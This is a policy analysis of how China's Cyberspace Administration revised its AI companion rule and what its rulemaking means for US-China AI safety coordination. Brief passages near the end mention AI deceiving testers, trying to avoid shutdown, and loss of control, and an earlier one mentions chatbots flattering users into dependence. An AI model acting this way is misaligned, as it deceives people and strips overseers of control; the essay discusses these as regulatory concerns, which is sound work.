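China already limits how long minors can play video games, and the generative AI rule contains a vague duty to prevent addiction. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the companion draft as the first detailed application of this approach to AI. In September 2025, a framework from the standards committee TC260 had listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk.

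American cases also influenced the debate. Chinese policy discussions often mention a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises an official explanation of the draft rules, written by Li Qiangzhi of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Li cited lawsuits against Character.AI and an Italian penalty against another companion app, Replika, but noted that the State Council had called for faster development of companion AI. The CAC therefore had reasons both to restrict these services and to help them grow.

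The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. It asked people to send letters to its Network Management Technology Bureau. If the bureau that receives comments also leads the drafting, as Sheehan assumes, then the bureau that led this draft did not lead any of the three main rules.

The final text came out on 10 April 2026, 75 days after comments closed. Unlike the labelling rule, it is a departmental rule, because the CAC issued it as a joint order with the National Development and Reform Commission, the market regulator, and the industry and public security ministries.

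### From emotional interaction to "continuous" emotional interaction

The draft covered public AI services that simulated human personality, thinking and communication and engaged in "emotional interaction". Singer and Sheehan pointed out that this definition could describe nearly every public chatbot. A user might ask an ordinary assistant for help with a spreadsheet, then mention a divorce and receive sympathy. Under a broad reading, the whole service would have had to adopt the draft's safeguards for AI companions.

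During the comment period, Jia and Long (2026) wrote in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a commentary for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that the term might need further clarification. Geopolitechs also asked whether general chatbots and language tutors would count.

The final text applies only to "continuous emotional interaction services", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*. It gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education, scientific research and similar services, unless they involve continuous emotional interaction.

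This change probably helped more companies than any other, but it didn't settle whether the rule covers general chatbots. A work assistant that someone talks to every night about being lonely could still fall under the rule, because the exclusion depends on how the service interacts with people as well as on its type. The text also doesn't define how long or how often someone must use a service for the interaction to be "continuous".

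According to Singer and Sheehan, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing had proposed a more technical test. An interaction would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the AI was actively recognising the user's emotions, what it recognised affected its replies, and it wrote in a "structured empathetic style". The final rule contains no such test. Hong belongs to TC260, which had already asked for submissions on a standard to accompany the rule, so a similar test could still appear in that standard.

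Scholars continued to criticise the definitions after the final text was published. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, found that the central concepts and the position of the regulated companies were not clear enough. They want the rule to distinguish direct providers from indirect ones, and to consider users' mental health when deciding who needs special protection. The CAC had instead deleted the draft's short definition of "provider".

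### Minors and older people

The CAC both tightened and relaxed the provisions on minors. Under the draft, a company could offer emotional companionship to anyone under 18 if a guardian gave explicit consent. The final text bans virtual relatives and virtual partners for all minors, even with a guardian's consent. For other companion services, it requires a guardian's consent only for children under 14.

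The CAC also dropped guardians' right to have a minor's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs had objected that, for example, parents could have the whole record erased after their 16-year-old had confided in a virtual companion for years. The final text lets users choose whether to delete or copy their chats. But if the companion was a virtual partner, the new ban would end the relationship, so the teenager could be worse off than under the draft.

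Parents keep other controls. Companies must provide a "minor mode" with time limits and reminders of real life, and must let guardians receive safety alerts, see a general summary of use, block particular characters and restrict spending. The final text adds a requirement that companies consider the needs of different age groups when designing these controls.

The CAC removed the draft's ban on services that imitate an older user's relatives or people with certain other relationships to the user. The ban would have stopped a company from offering an older widower a chatbot that imitated his late wife or his absent son. The final text instead requires companies to guide older users, warn them clearly about safety risks and respond to their requests for help. Like the draft, it also encourages the use of AI companions for older people. The CAC has not explained why it removed the ban.

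### Dependence and suicide risk

Both versions prohibit companies from aiming to addict users, control them psychologically or replace their real social contact, and both require an easy way to leave a conversation. The final text adds a ban on "excessively catering to users" in ways that create dependence and harm their real relationships. This addresses a chatbot that keeps people talking by agreeing with whatever they say, even if it never makes a false promise.

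The draft was much more specific about emergencies. It required a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. A company with millions of users would have needed trained staff available at all hours. Singer and Sheehan also cite Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse.

The final text no longer requires a human to take over the conversation. When a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, companies must still offer help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. They must now do the same when they discover that a user of any age faces or has suffered a major financial loss. The draft required them to contact someone about threats to property only for older users. The CAC made the emergency procedure more practical for companies but widened the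 circumstances in which a private conversation could lead to a call to a relative.

In August 2026, after the rule had taken effect, Xin Yanyan of Fudan University still considered the limits of such intervention unsettled. In an interview published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin said that balancing user protection with respect for users' autonomy would need continuing attention.

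### Users' conversations as training data

The draft prohibited companies from using conversations or sensitive personal information to train models unless the user gave separate consent, meaning agreement to that particular use. Most Chinese AI services trained on conversations by default and let people opt out. Geopolitechs warned that the draft would make this data almost impossible for companies to obtain. Singer and Sheehan called the provision "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely".

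The final text requires separate consent only for conversation data that is also sensitive personal information. A company could therefore use a chat about films without separate consent, but not a chat about an illness. This may not help companies much, because people tell AI companions a great deal about their health and private lives, and separating out the sensitive parts could be difficult. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, another commentary for Han Kun (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), still advised that services might have to change their opt-out systems.

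The CAC also removed a requirement that training data "reflect excellent traditional Chinese culture", which Geopolitechs had found hard to turn into practical compliance measures. The data must still meet the requirements of core socialist values.

Most of the remaining changes concern the way companies and regulators carry out the rule.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | Reminders at first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence | A general duty to tell users, with reminders on signs of dependence |
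| After two hours of continuous use | Prompt the user to take a break | Remind the user of the time spent |
| Emergency contacts at registration | Minors and older people | Users in general, where necessary |
| Audits of how companies handle minors' data | Every year | As state provisions require, with no frequency given |
| Major security risks | Restrict the service, keep records and report to regulators | Restrict the service and keep records |
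| Company security assessments | Sent to the provincial internet regulator | The provincial regulator also shares information with other departments |
| Fines where no higher law applies | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases; up to 200,000 yuan for harm to life or health |

The user thresholds for a security assessment did not change. They are still one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

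### Did public criticism change the companion rule?

Geopolitechs described a heated discussion of the draft among Chinese AI specialists and in independent media, and Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone for Global AI* reported on the plans for foreign readers. Geopolitechs explained the difficulties for start-ups making companion apps and AI toys, but didn't quote any of these companies. No AI company is known to have published its own submission.

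The revisions match the published criticism fairly closely on scope, training data, human takeover and guardians' power to delete chats. The evidence that critics influenced the rules is weaker than in the generative AI case, where experts are known to have sent their criticism to the CAC. Singer and Sheehan's article appeared on 26 February, a month after the comment deadline, so it is more useful as a prediction than as evidence of influence. Before anyone outside government had seen the final text, they expected the CAC to soften the training-data duty because of its cost to Chinese AI companies. Officials and other ministries could probably see that problem too.

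Other changes went beyond this criticism or against it. None of these commentators asked for fines or for an outright ban on virtual partners for minors. Parents or schools may have asked for the ban in comments that the CAC didn't publish, or another agency may have wanted it. Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that a CAC official listed possible harm to minors among the reasons for the final rule, but the official didn't explain in those remarks why parental consent was no longer enough.

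The economic agencies probably influenced the new clauses on development. The final text commits the state to supporting work on algorithms, software frameworks, chips and technical standards, and to exploring electronic signatures. It also encourages companion services for children and people with special needs. The generative AI rule had gained similar clauses, probably for the same reason.

### Do the two rules fit Brussee's findings?

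The companion rule fits the finding on agencies, since five agencies signed it and its contents changed substantially. The labelling rule fits less well, because it changed less than the deep synthesis rule even though four agencies signed it, one more than signed the deep synthesis rule. One more signature also seems too small a difference to explain why the companion rule changed so much more than the labelling rule.

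Which agencies sign a rule may matter more than how many do. Of the five AI rules, the National Development and Reform Commission signed only those on generative AI and AI companions. The main duties in both changed substantially, and both gained provisions on developing the industry. The commission may have caused these changes or signed because of them. Five rules are too few to tell, and the pattern is visible only in hindsight. The next draft that the commission signs would be a better test.

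Whether the labelling rule fits Brussee's theory about the strength of the CAC's preferences depends on how one classifies the rule. Brussee rated the CAC's preferences on AI as moderate, which would predict a good deal of change. But labels also help the authorities trace and control online content, where Brussee rated the CAC's preferences as strong. Trivium China linked the rule to regulators' fear that AI output would break censorship rules. If the rule counts as content control, its stability fits Brussee's theory. But choosing that category after seeing the result would make the theory almost impossible to disprove.

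The companion rule avoids that problem because it could count as either AI or consumer protection, and Brussee found more change in both categories. But it also shows that a heavily revised draft doesn't necessarily mean the CAC gave way. Protecting minors from addiction was a long-standing Chinese policy, and the CAC made that policy stricter when it revised the draft's provisions on virtual partners.

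Differences in preparation may also explain the difference between the two rules. The labelling rule added detail to companies' existing duties, and it followed technical trials and came with a matching standard. The companion rule was China's first on its subject, and its draft included duties that would have been hard to carry out, such as having a person take over from the AI. Brussee found that documents on new subjects did not generally change more than others, but did not measure how thoroughly the CAC had tested drafts before publishing them.

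Brussee's correlations were weak enough to allow many exceptions, so a single case can't refute them or add much support. The word "continuous" in the companion rule's definition would also barely affect Brussee's similarity scores, although it helped remove many ordinary chatbots from the rule's scope.

### The draft on digital virtual humans

The CAC's draft rule on digital virtual humans, such as AI presenters, virtual pop stars and lifelike customer service agents, could eventually be a third case in this comparison. The CAC published the draft on 3 April 2026, a week before the companion rule came out, and comments closed on 6 May. Han Kun's *新法规目录* (2026), a monthly list of new rules, names the CAC as the only issuing agency. It is unclear whether the CAC has since issued a final version, so the draft can't yet support or weaken Brussee's findings.

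The companion rule covers how an AI system behaves towards people, whereas this draft mainly covers whose identity the system uses. Duan, Wang and colleagues explain that a company would need a person's separate consent before using sensitive personal information, such as a face scan, to create a virtual human. If the person withdrew consent, the company would have to shut the virtual human down. The draft also covers the use of dead people's identities and protects well-known stage names and online names.

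The draft divides responsibility among technical suppliers, service providers, the businesses or people who use the service, and the platforms that distribute the content. A shop that hired a virtual presenter modelled on one of its employees would have to keep a notice with the words "digital human" on screen throughout its broadcasts. As the user of the service, the shop would also share the provider's duties to review content and respond to emergencies. Small businesses may find those duties difficult, so they are likely candidates for change in a final text.

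## What do these procedures mean for international coordination on AI safety?

Foreign companies and governments can read and comment on the CAC's drafts months before the rules take effect. They have some chance of changing details, but little say over whether China regulates a subject at all. The main US-Chinese commitments on AI in 2026 came from the two countries' leaders, outside these procedures, though China would still need new domestic rules to carry some of them out.

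### How foreigners can comment

Foreign companies can comment on a CAC draft through the same channels as Chinese ones. Brussee describes commenting as a one-way process, usually with a single round and no regular way to discuss the comments with officials. The Rules Procedure doesn't limit who may respond to a published draft, so a foreign government could also comment, though it has diplomatic and trade channels as well.

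Companies with staff in China have better options. When Barry wrote about Chinese rulemaking in 2019, many foreign companies employed government affairs specialists in Beijing, and trade groups regularly met national and provincial officials. Anna Ashton of the US-China Business Council said officials had even begun to ask for the council's opinions.

Barry also reports complaints that Jamie Horsley had collected about the formal process. Many central departments had allowed 15 days or less for comments on major regulations. Some drafts appeared in obscure places, or several days after the comment period had begun. Such problems hurt foreign companies most, because they have to translate a draft and often need approval from head office before they respond. The CAC avoided the worst of these problems by posting its AI drafts on its own website for about a month.

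Little of what foreign groups told the CAC about AI is public. One public example is the European Union Chamber of Commerce's feedback on the labelling standard, which was about compliance, not dangers from advanced AI. Comments by foreign governments on the CAC's AI drafts are hard to find, if any exist.

### What China promised the World Trade Organization

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, it agreed in its accession protocol to enforce only published measures on trade in goods and services, intellectual property and foreign exchange. It also agreed to allow a reasonable period for comment before implementing these measures, except for national security measures, some monetary measures and any whose publication would impede law enforcement.

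A rule on chatbots affects foreign companies that want to offer them in China, so it probably counts as a measure on trade in services under China's WTO accession protocol. But the protocol adds little to the Rules Procedure. An agency could adopt a final text first and take comments before it came into force. The protocol sets no minimum number of days for comment and doesn't require a reply to comments, and China could invoke the security exception for many AI rules. The protocol's main advantage is that another government can raise a breach at the WTO, whereas a foreign company has few ways to challenge a Chinese rule.

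Governments have a stronger right to be heard on compulsory technical standards for products. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country must notify the others of a planned standard that departs from international ones and could significantly affect trade. It must then accept written comments, discuss them on request and take them into account. This could matter for AI safety, because China puts many of its detailed requirements into standards. However, the agreement covers goods, and it is unclear how far it would apply to an online chatbot.

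Even a formal request at the WTO may achieve little. In September 2017 the United States asked China, in the WTO's services council, to delay planned restrictions on sending data abroad until it had addressed other countries' concerns. China later adopted strict restrictions anyway.

### The reversal on data exports

The CAC's 2022 measures on data exports required many companies to pass a government security assessment before sending data out of China. For example, a company needed one if it had exported personal information about 100,000 people, or sensitive information about 10,000, since the start of the previous year. According to Brussee, the measures proved unenforceable. They paralysed the CAC's local offices, which approved only a handful of exports in the first year or two.

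In March 2024 the CAC issued new provisions that lifted many of these constraints. Companies no longer needed an assessment to send personal information abroad if it was required to book a customer's flight or hotel or, in many cases, to manage their own staff. The CAC also raised the threshold for ordinary personal information from 100,000 people to a million.

Business pressure probably contributed. Companies had complained about the measures, and in August 2023 the State Council promised foreign investors easier data transfers as part of a wider effort to attract investment. The next month, the CAC published a draft of the new provisions and gave the public 18 days to comment. But Brussee cautions that public consultation doesn't always directly cause such reversals. The CAC also had its own reason to act, since its offices couldn't process the applications.

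The pressure also had limits. The strict measures were in force for more than 18 months before the CAC relaxed them. It then gave up controls that it couldn't run but kept those closest to its security concerns. Companies still need an assessment to export "important data", a category tied to national security, and the threshold for sensitive personal information stayed at 10,000 people.

This is an awkward precedent for AI safety because companies and foreign governments both wanted looser rules on data exports. An agreement on AI safety would often require stricter rules, such as more testing before a company releases a model. Companies might then press the CAC to relax a commitment that foreign governments wanted it to keep.

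### Comment drafts as early notice

The CAC's five main AI rules, including those on labels and companions, took effect between 126 days (generative AI) and 352 days (labelling) after their drafts came out. Foreign governments therefore had between four months and almost a year to study what China was planning.

Governments could use the time between a draft rule and the final one to coordinate. Suppose the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft that required developers to report when a model showed dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Another government planning a similar requirement could compare definitions, ask Chinese officials what they meant and adjust its own text. If both sides waited until their rules were final, companies might have to run two sets of tests for the same danger.

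A draft is good evidence of what the CAC is worried about but weaker evidence of what companies will have to do. A government that had copied the generative AI draft's accuracy duty, or the companion draft's requirement for a person to take over in an emergency, would have adopted a policy that China then dropped. The drafts' content controls changed much less.

Some important requirements, such as the CAC's tests of chatbots before launch, never appear in a draft rule. The CAC also doesn't seek comment on documents it issues under its Party name. Anyone following Chinese AI safety policy would need to watch technical standards and talk to companies as well as read draft rules.

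Official plans give even earlier notice, but they are less reliable. The State Council listed an AI law among its projects in 2023, dropped it in 2025 and returned to the subject in 2026.

### Does a completed procedure make a commitment more likely to last?

Governments negotiating with China want to know whether its commitments will last if its leaders' priorities change. A binding rule that has gone through the full procedure looks more durable than an official's statement, because several agencies have signed it, government lawyers have checked it and companies have spent money on complying. The text is public, so outsiders can compare it with what regulators do. To amend the rule, the CAC would have to publish a new draft and take comments again, so outsiders would see a reversal before it took effect.

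The data export case suggests that this protection is weak. Once the CAC decided to change course, it went from a draft to a final text in less than six months. Regulators can also enforce a rule less strictly without changing its text. And a completed procedure doesn't prove that ministries or companies support the result.

China may also revise its AI rules often as the technology changes. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary of press reports, says that a planning official promised regular reviews and updates to outdated provisions. This is sensible, but it means other governments can't treat any particular requirement as permanent.

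Better evidence of a lasting commitment would be that the rule serves an aim the leadership has for its own reasons, or that regulators enforce it even when doing so hurts other interests. The CAC's content controls meet the first test and have been kept in one rule after another. A rule on extreme risks would be more convincing if the economic ministries had signed it and regulators had then delayed a leading Chinese company's model under it.

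### Expert networks as a channel for technical ideas

Experts already carry ideas about AI regulation across borders. Chinese debates about deepfakes and delivery algorithms, for example, drew on American research. Researchers could also share methods for testing dangerous models, even when their governments can't agree on a joint statement.

Advisers have an advantage over public commenters because they can influence a text before the CAC publishes it. Brussee notes that closed-door consultation could have more impact than public consultation. Some of the institutions involved, such as the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, also work on AI safety.

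The objection is that foreign researchers can't control what happens to an idea or find out whether it reached Chinese policymakers. Even Tencent, whose term "deep synthesis" the CAC adopted, didn't get the separate treatment it wanted for useful applications. A foreign proposal for testing models for dangerous abilities could similarly become another test for forbidden political content.

Official talks may not include the people who could use technical ideas. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at a US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Testing specialists can do little with diplomats who have no authority over testing, and the diplomats may have nobody to discuss the politics with.

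Brookings lists several issues that the United States and China still need to settle, including open-source models, China's access to American models, how the talks relate to US controls on chip exports, and who should take part. Including people from TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, or from the bureaus that draft AI rules would be a practical improvement. They could use a testing method directly in their own work, if their superiors allowed it.

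### Would consultation matter for extreme risks?

Brussee found that the CAC's drafts changed least where the agency had strong security preferences. The same might be true of rules on extreme risks such as loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. But this is an inference, because none of the study's 25 pairs of documents dealt mainly with such risks.

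One reason to expect little change is that China's leaders may treat loss of control over AI as a national security issue. They would then probably settle the main points before the public saw a draft, as they did with the Cybersecurity Law. Officials could also decide that the law requires them to keep some drafts secret.

But the strong preferences in Brussee's study mostly concerned censorship, critical infrastructure and the CAC's own powers. People who object to censorship are asking the Party to give up control, while someone who points out that a company could cheat on a test for loss of control is helping the authorities keep it. Officials also have much less experience with such tests than with removing posts, so they have more to learn from outsiders. Brussee notes that even where the CAC has strong preferences, it takes comments seriously when they would help it carry out its policy.

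Economic interests could also weaken a safety rule. If a proposed test would delay China's most advanced models, companies could press for an easier one, as some appear to have pressed for looser requirements in the generative AI rule. A draft rule on loss of control that was heavily revised might therefore end up weaker than the original.

Leaders would most likely decide in private whether to regulate an extreme risk, while outsiders could influence how companies had to test for it. Specific technical advice would then be more useful than general appeals for caution, especially before a draft came out. Researchers could check this guess if China published its first draft rule devoted to loss of control.

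### How China would make a national AI law

A national AI law would go through a longer and more open procedure than a departmental rule. Government agencies normally draft such a bill, and the Ministry of Justice then consults on it and revises it. The draft Finance Law took this route in 2026. The central bank and other financial agencies prepared the text, the ministry held a public consultation, and a State Council meeting approved the bill before it went to the legislature.

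The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress then normally gives a bill three readings, each at a separate session, and usually publishes the draft for comment after the first. When a bill on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors reached this stage, the committee's staff sent it to central departments, local legislatures, universities and research institutes. They put the full text online, held meetings with experts and visited four provinces. A foreign company or government interested in an AI law could therefore have at least two chances to comment, one during the ministry's work and one in the legislature.

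The legislature also publishes explanations of its changes to bills. A set from June 2026, collected by NPC Observer, describes how a committee of legislators revised several bills. On a bill about activities in Antarctica, for example, some departments, local authorities and members of the public asked for higher fines for environmental damage. The committee agreed and recommended adding fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for serious cases.

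The committee explained six changes to the Antarctic bill and named the public among those who had asked for each one. On a bill about firefighters, it named the public for only one of four changes. This suggests the committee does not credit the public automatically. The CAC published nothing comparable for its AI rules.

Even so, these explanations group members of the public with ministries and local governments, without names or numbers, so a reader can't tell whose request mattered most. They also mostly cover suggestions that led to changes. More openness about the process doesn't mean that the public can overrule the Party. When commenters disagreed about which subjects the bill on prosecutors' lawsuits should cover, the committee said that the choice should follow the Party leadership's decisions, the constitution and practical needs.

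| | Departmental rule | National law |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency's leadership, with any co-issuing agencies | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee |
| Stages of discussion | A leadership meeting | Normally three readings |
| Public comment | Usually one round | Often a round by the Ministry of Justice and at least one by the legislature |
| Public explanation of changes | Not required | The legislature publishes reports on the main changes |
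| New crimes | Not possible | Possible |

The legislature can move quickly once it has a bill. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that a bill against cross-border corruption had its first reading on 25 August. The Standing Committee passed it at its next session, on 6 November. An AI law would probably take longer, because it would affect more ministries and companies, and agencies first have to agree on a text to submit.

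### The latest timetable

The government wants an AI law but has set no date for it. In its annual legislative plan, published on 11 May 2026, the State Council called for faster work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day. As quoted in Legal Daily, it told the bodies concerned to get on with research and drafting, and said legislators would consider the bill "as circumstances allow". The bill was in the plan's preparatory category, so the legislature had not committed to a reading that year.

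Officials later repeated the promise. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said on 31 July that it would speed up work on the law, according to Sina's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the commission's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would draw on its experience of governing AI and accelerate "basic and comprehensive" legislation. Caixin reported the remarks and noted that China still had no unified national AI law.

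Wang also announced plans for safety standards and ethical guidelines covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. This could be important for coordination, because the generative AI rule applies only to services offered to the public. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it inside the company for months without offering it to the public. These standards could cover that period, but Wang gave no details of what they would require or when they would apply.

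The legal form of China's AI rules will matter as much as their content. A compulsory standard would bind companies directly, unlike the recommended standards China has mostly used for AI so far. A departmental rule would need a basis in a law or State Council text.

Existing law may already give regulators some basis for inspecting models that companies only use internally. Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision" of AI (translated by Cowhig (2026) in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*). But that sentence describes what the state will do and doesn't list duties for developers. A specific article in an AI law would be a much firmer basis for such inspections.

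### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The diplomacy has moved faster than the legislation. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to a Chinese spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists were cautious about how much the talks would achieve. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) discusses whether the two countries could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation.

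At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts told the broadcaster that the summit's working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating, although the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

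The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The two leaders also disagreed on wider cooperation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

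China has also worked through a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. On 6 November 2026, the Standing Committee ratified the agreement to establish it, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. Two days earlier, senior legislators had heard a report on the agreement and reviewed a draft decision to ratify it, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026). This commitment therefore went through the domestic procedure for treaties, not the one for major administrative decisions.

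### Which commitments need domestic rules?

The leaders made most of these commitments without any of the steps the CAC follows when it writes a rule. Carrying them out may require those steps, because a promise between governments doesn't by itself impose obligations on Chinese companies.

| Commitment | Who made it | What China would need to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | The two leaders | No new rule |
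| A channel for AI incidents | The two leaders | No new rule to pass messages; probably one to make companies report more kinds of incident |
| Human involvement in military decisions | The two leaders, according to Bessent | Military orders or regulations |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Governments, with ratification by China's legislature | Depends on the duties in the agreement |
| Safety standards for the AI life cycle | China's economic planning agency | Published standards, and a way to make companies follow them |

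Domestic rules matter for the incident channel because officials can warn another country only about incidents they know of. The generative AI rule requires Chinese companies to report illegal content, and other laws cover cybersecurity incidents. These requirements might not cover a model that deceived its testers or tried to avoid being shut down during an internal experiment. To learn about such cases reliably, China would probably need a rule that defined them, set a deadline for reporting and covered models before their release.

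Writing that rule would involve the ministries and companies that the leaders could leave out of a summit. Developers might object that reports would expose trade secrets, and the security agencies might not want the details to reach the United States. The AI companion rule is a minor precedent, because the CAC dropped a duty to report major security risks to regulators when it revised the draft. Drafters could also narrow a duty to report incidents before the final text, even after Xi had endorsed the channel.

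Military AI is outside this process. The Central Military Commission makes China's military regulations, and the Rules Procedure doesn't apply to them. Foreign governments shouldn't expect a comment draft on human control of weapons, so the lack of one wouldn't show that China had failed to act. To find out whether it had acted, they would need evidence from military talks, exercises or intelligence.

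For civilian AI, published drafts can help other governments check whether a diplomatic promise is having any effect. If the incident channel is meant to cover private developers, US officials could ask which Chinese agency will write the reporting duty, what legal basis it will use and when it will publish a draft. They could then compare the draft with what the leaders announced, and the final text with the draft.
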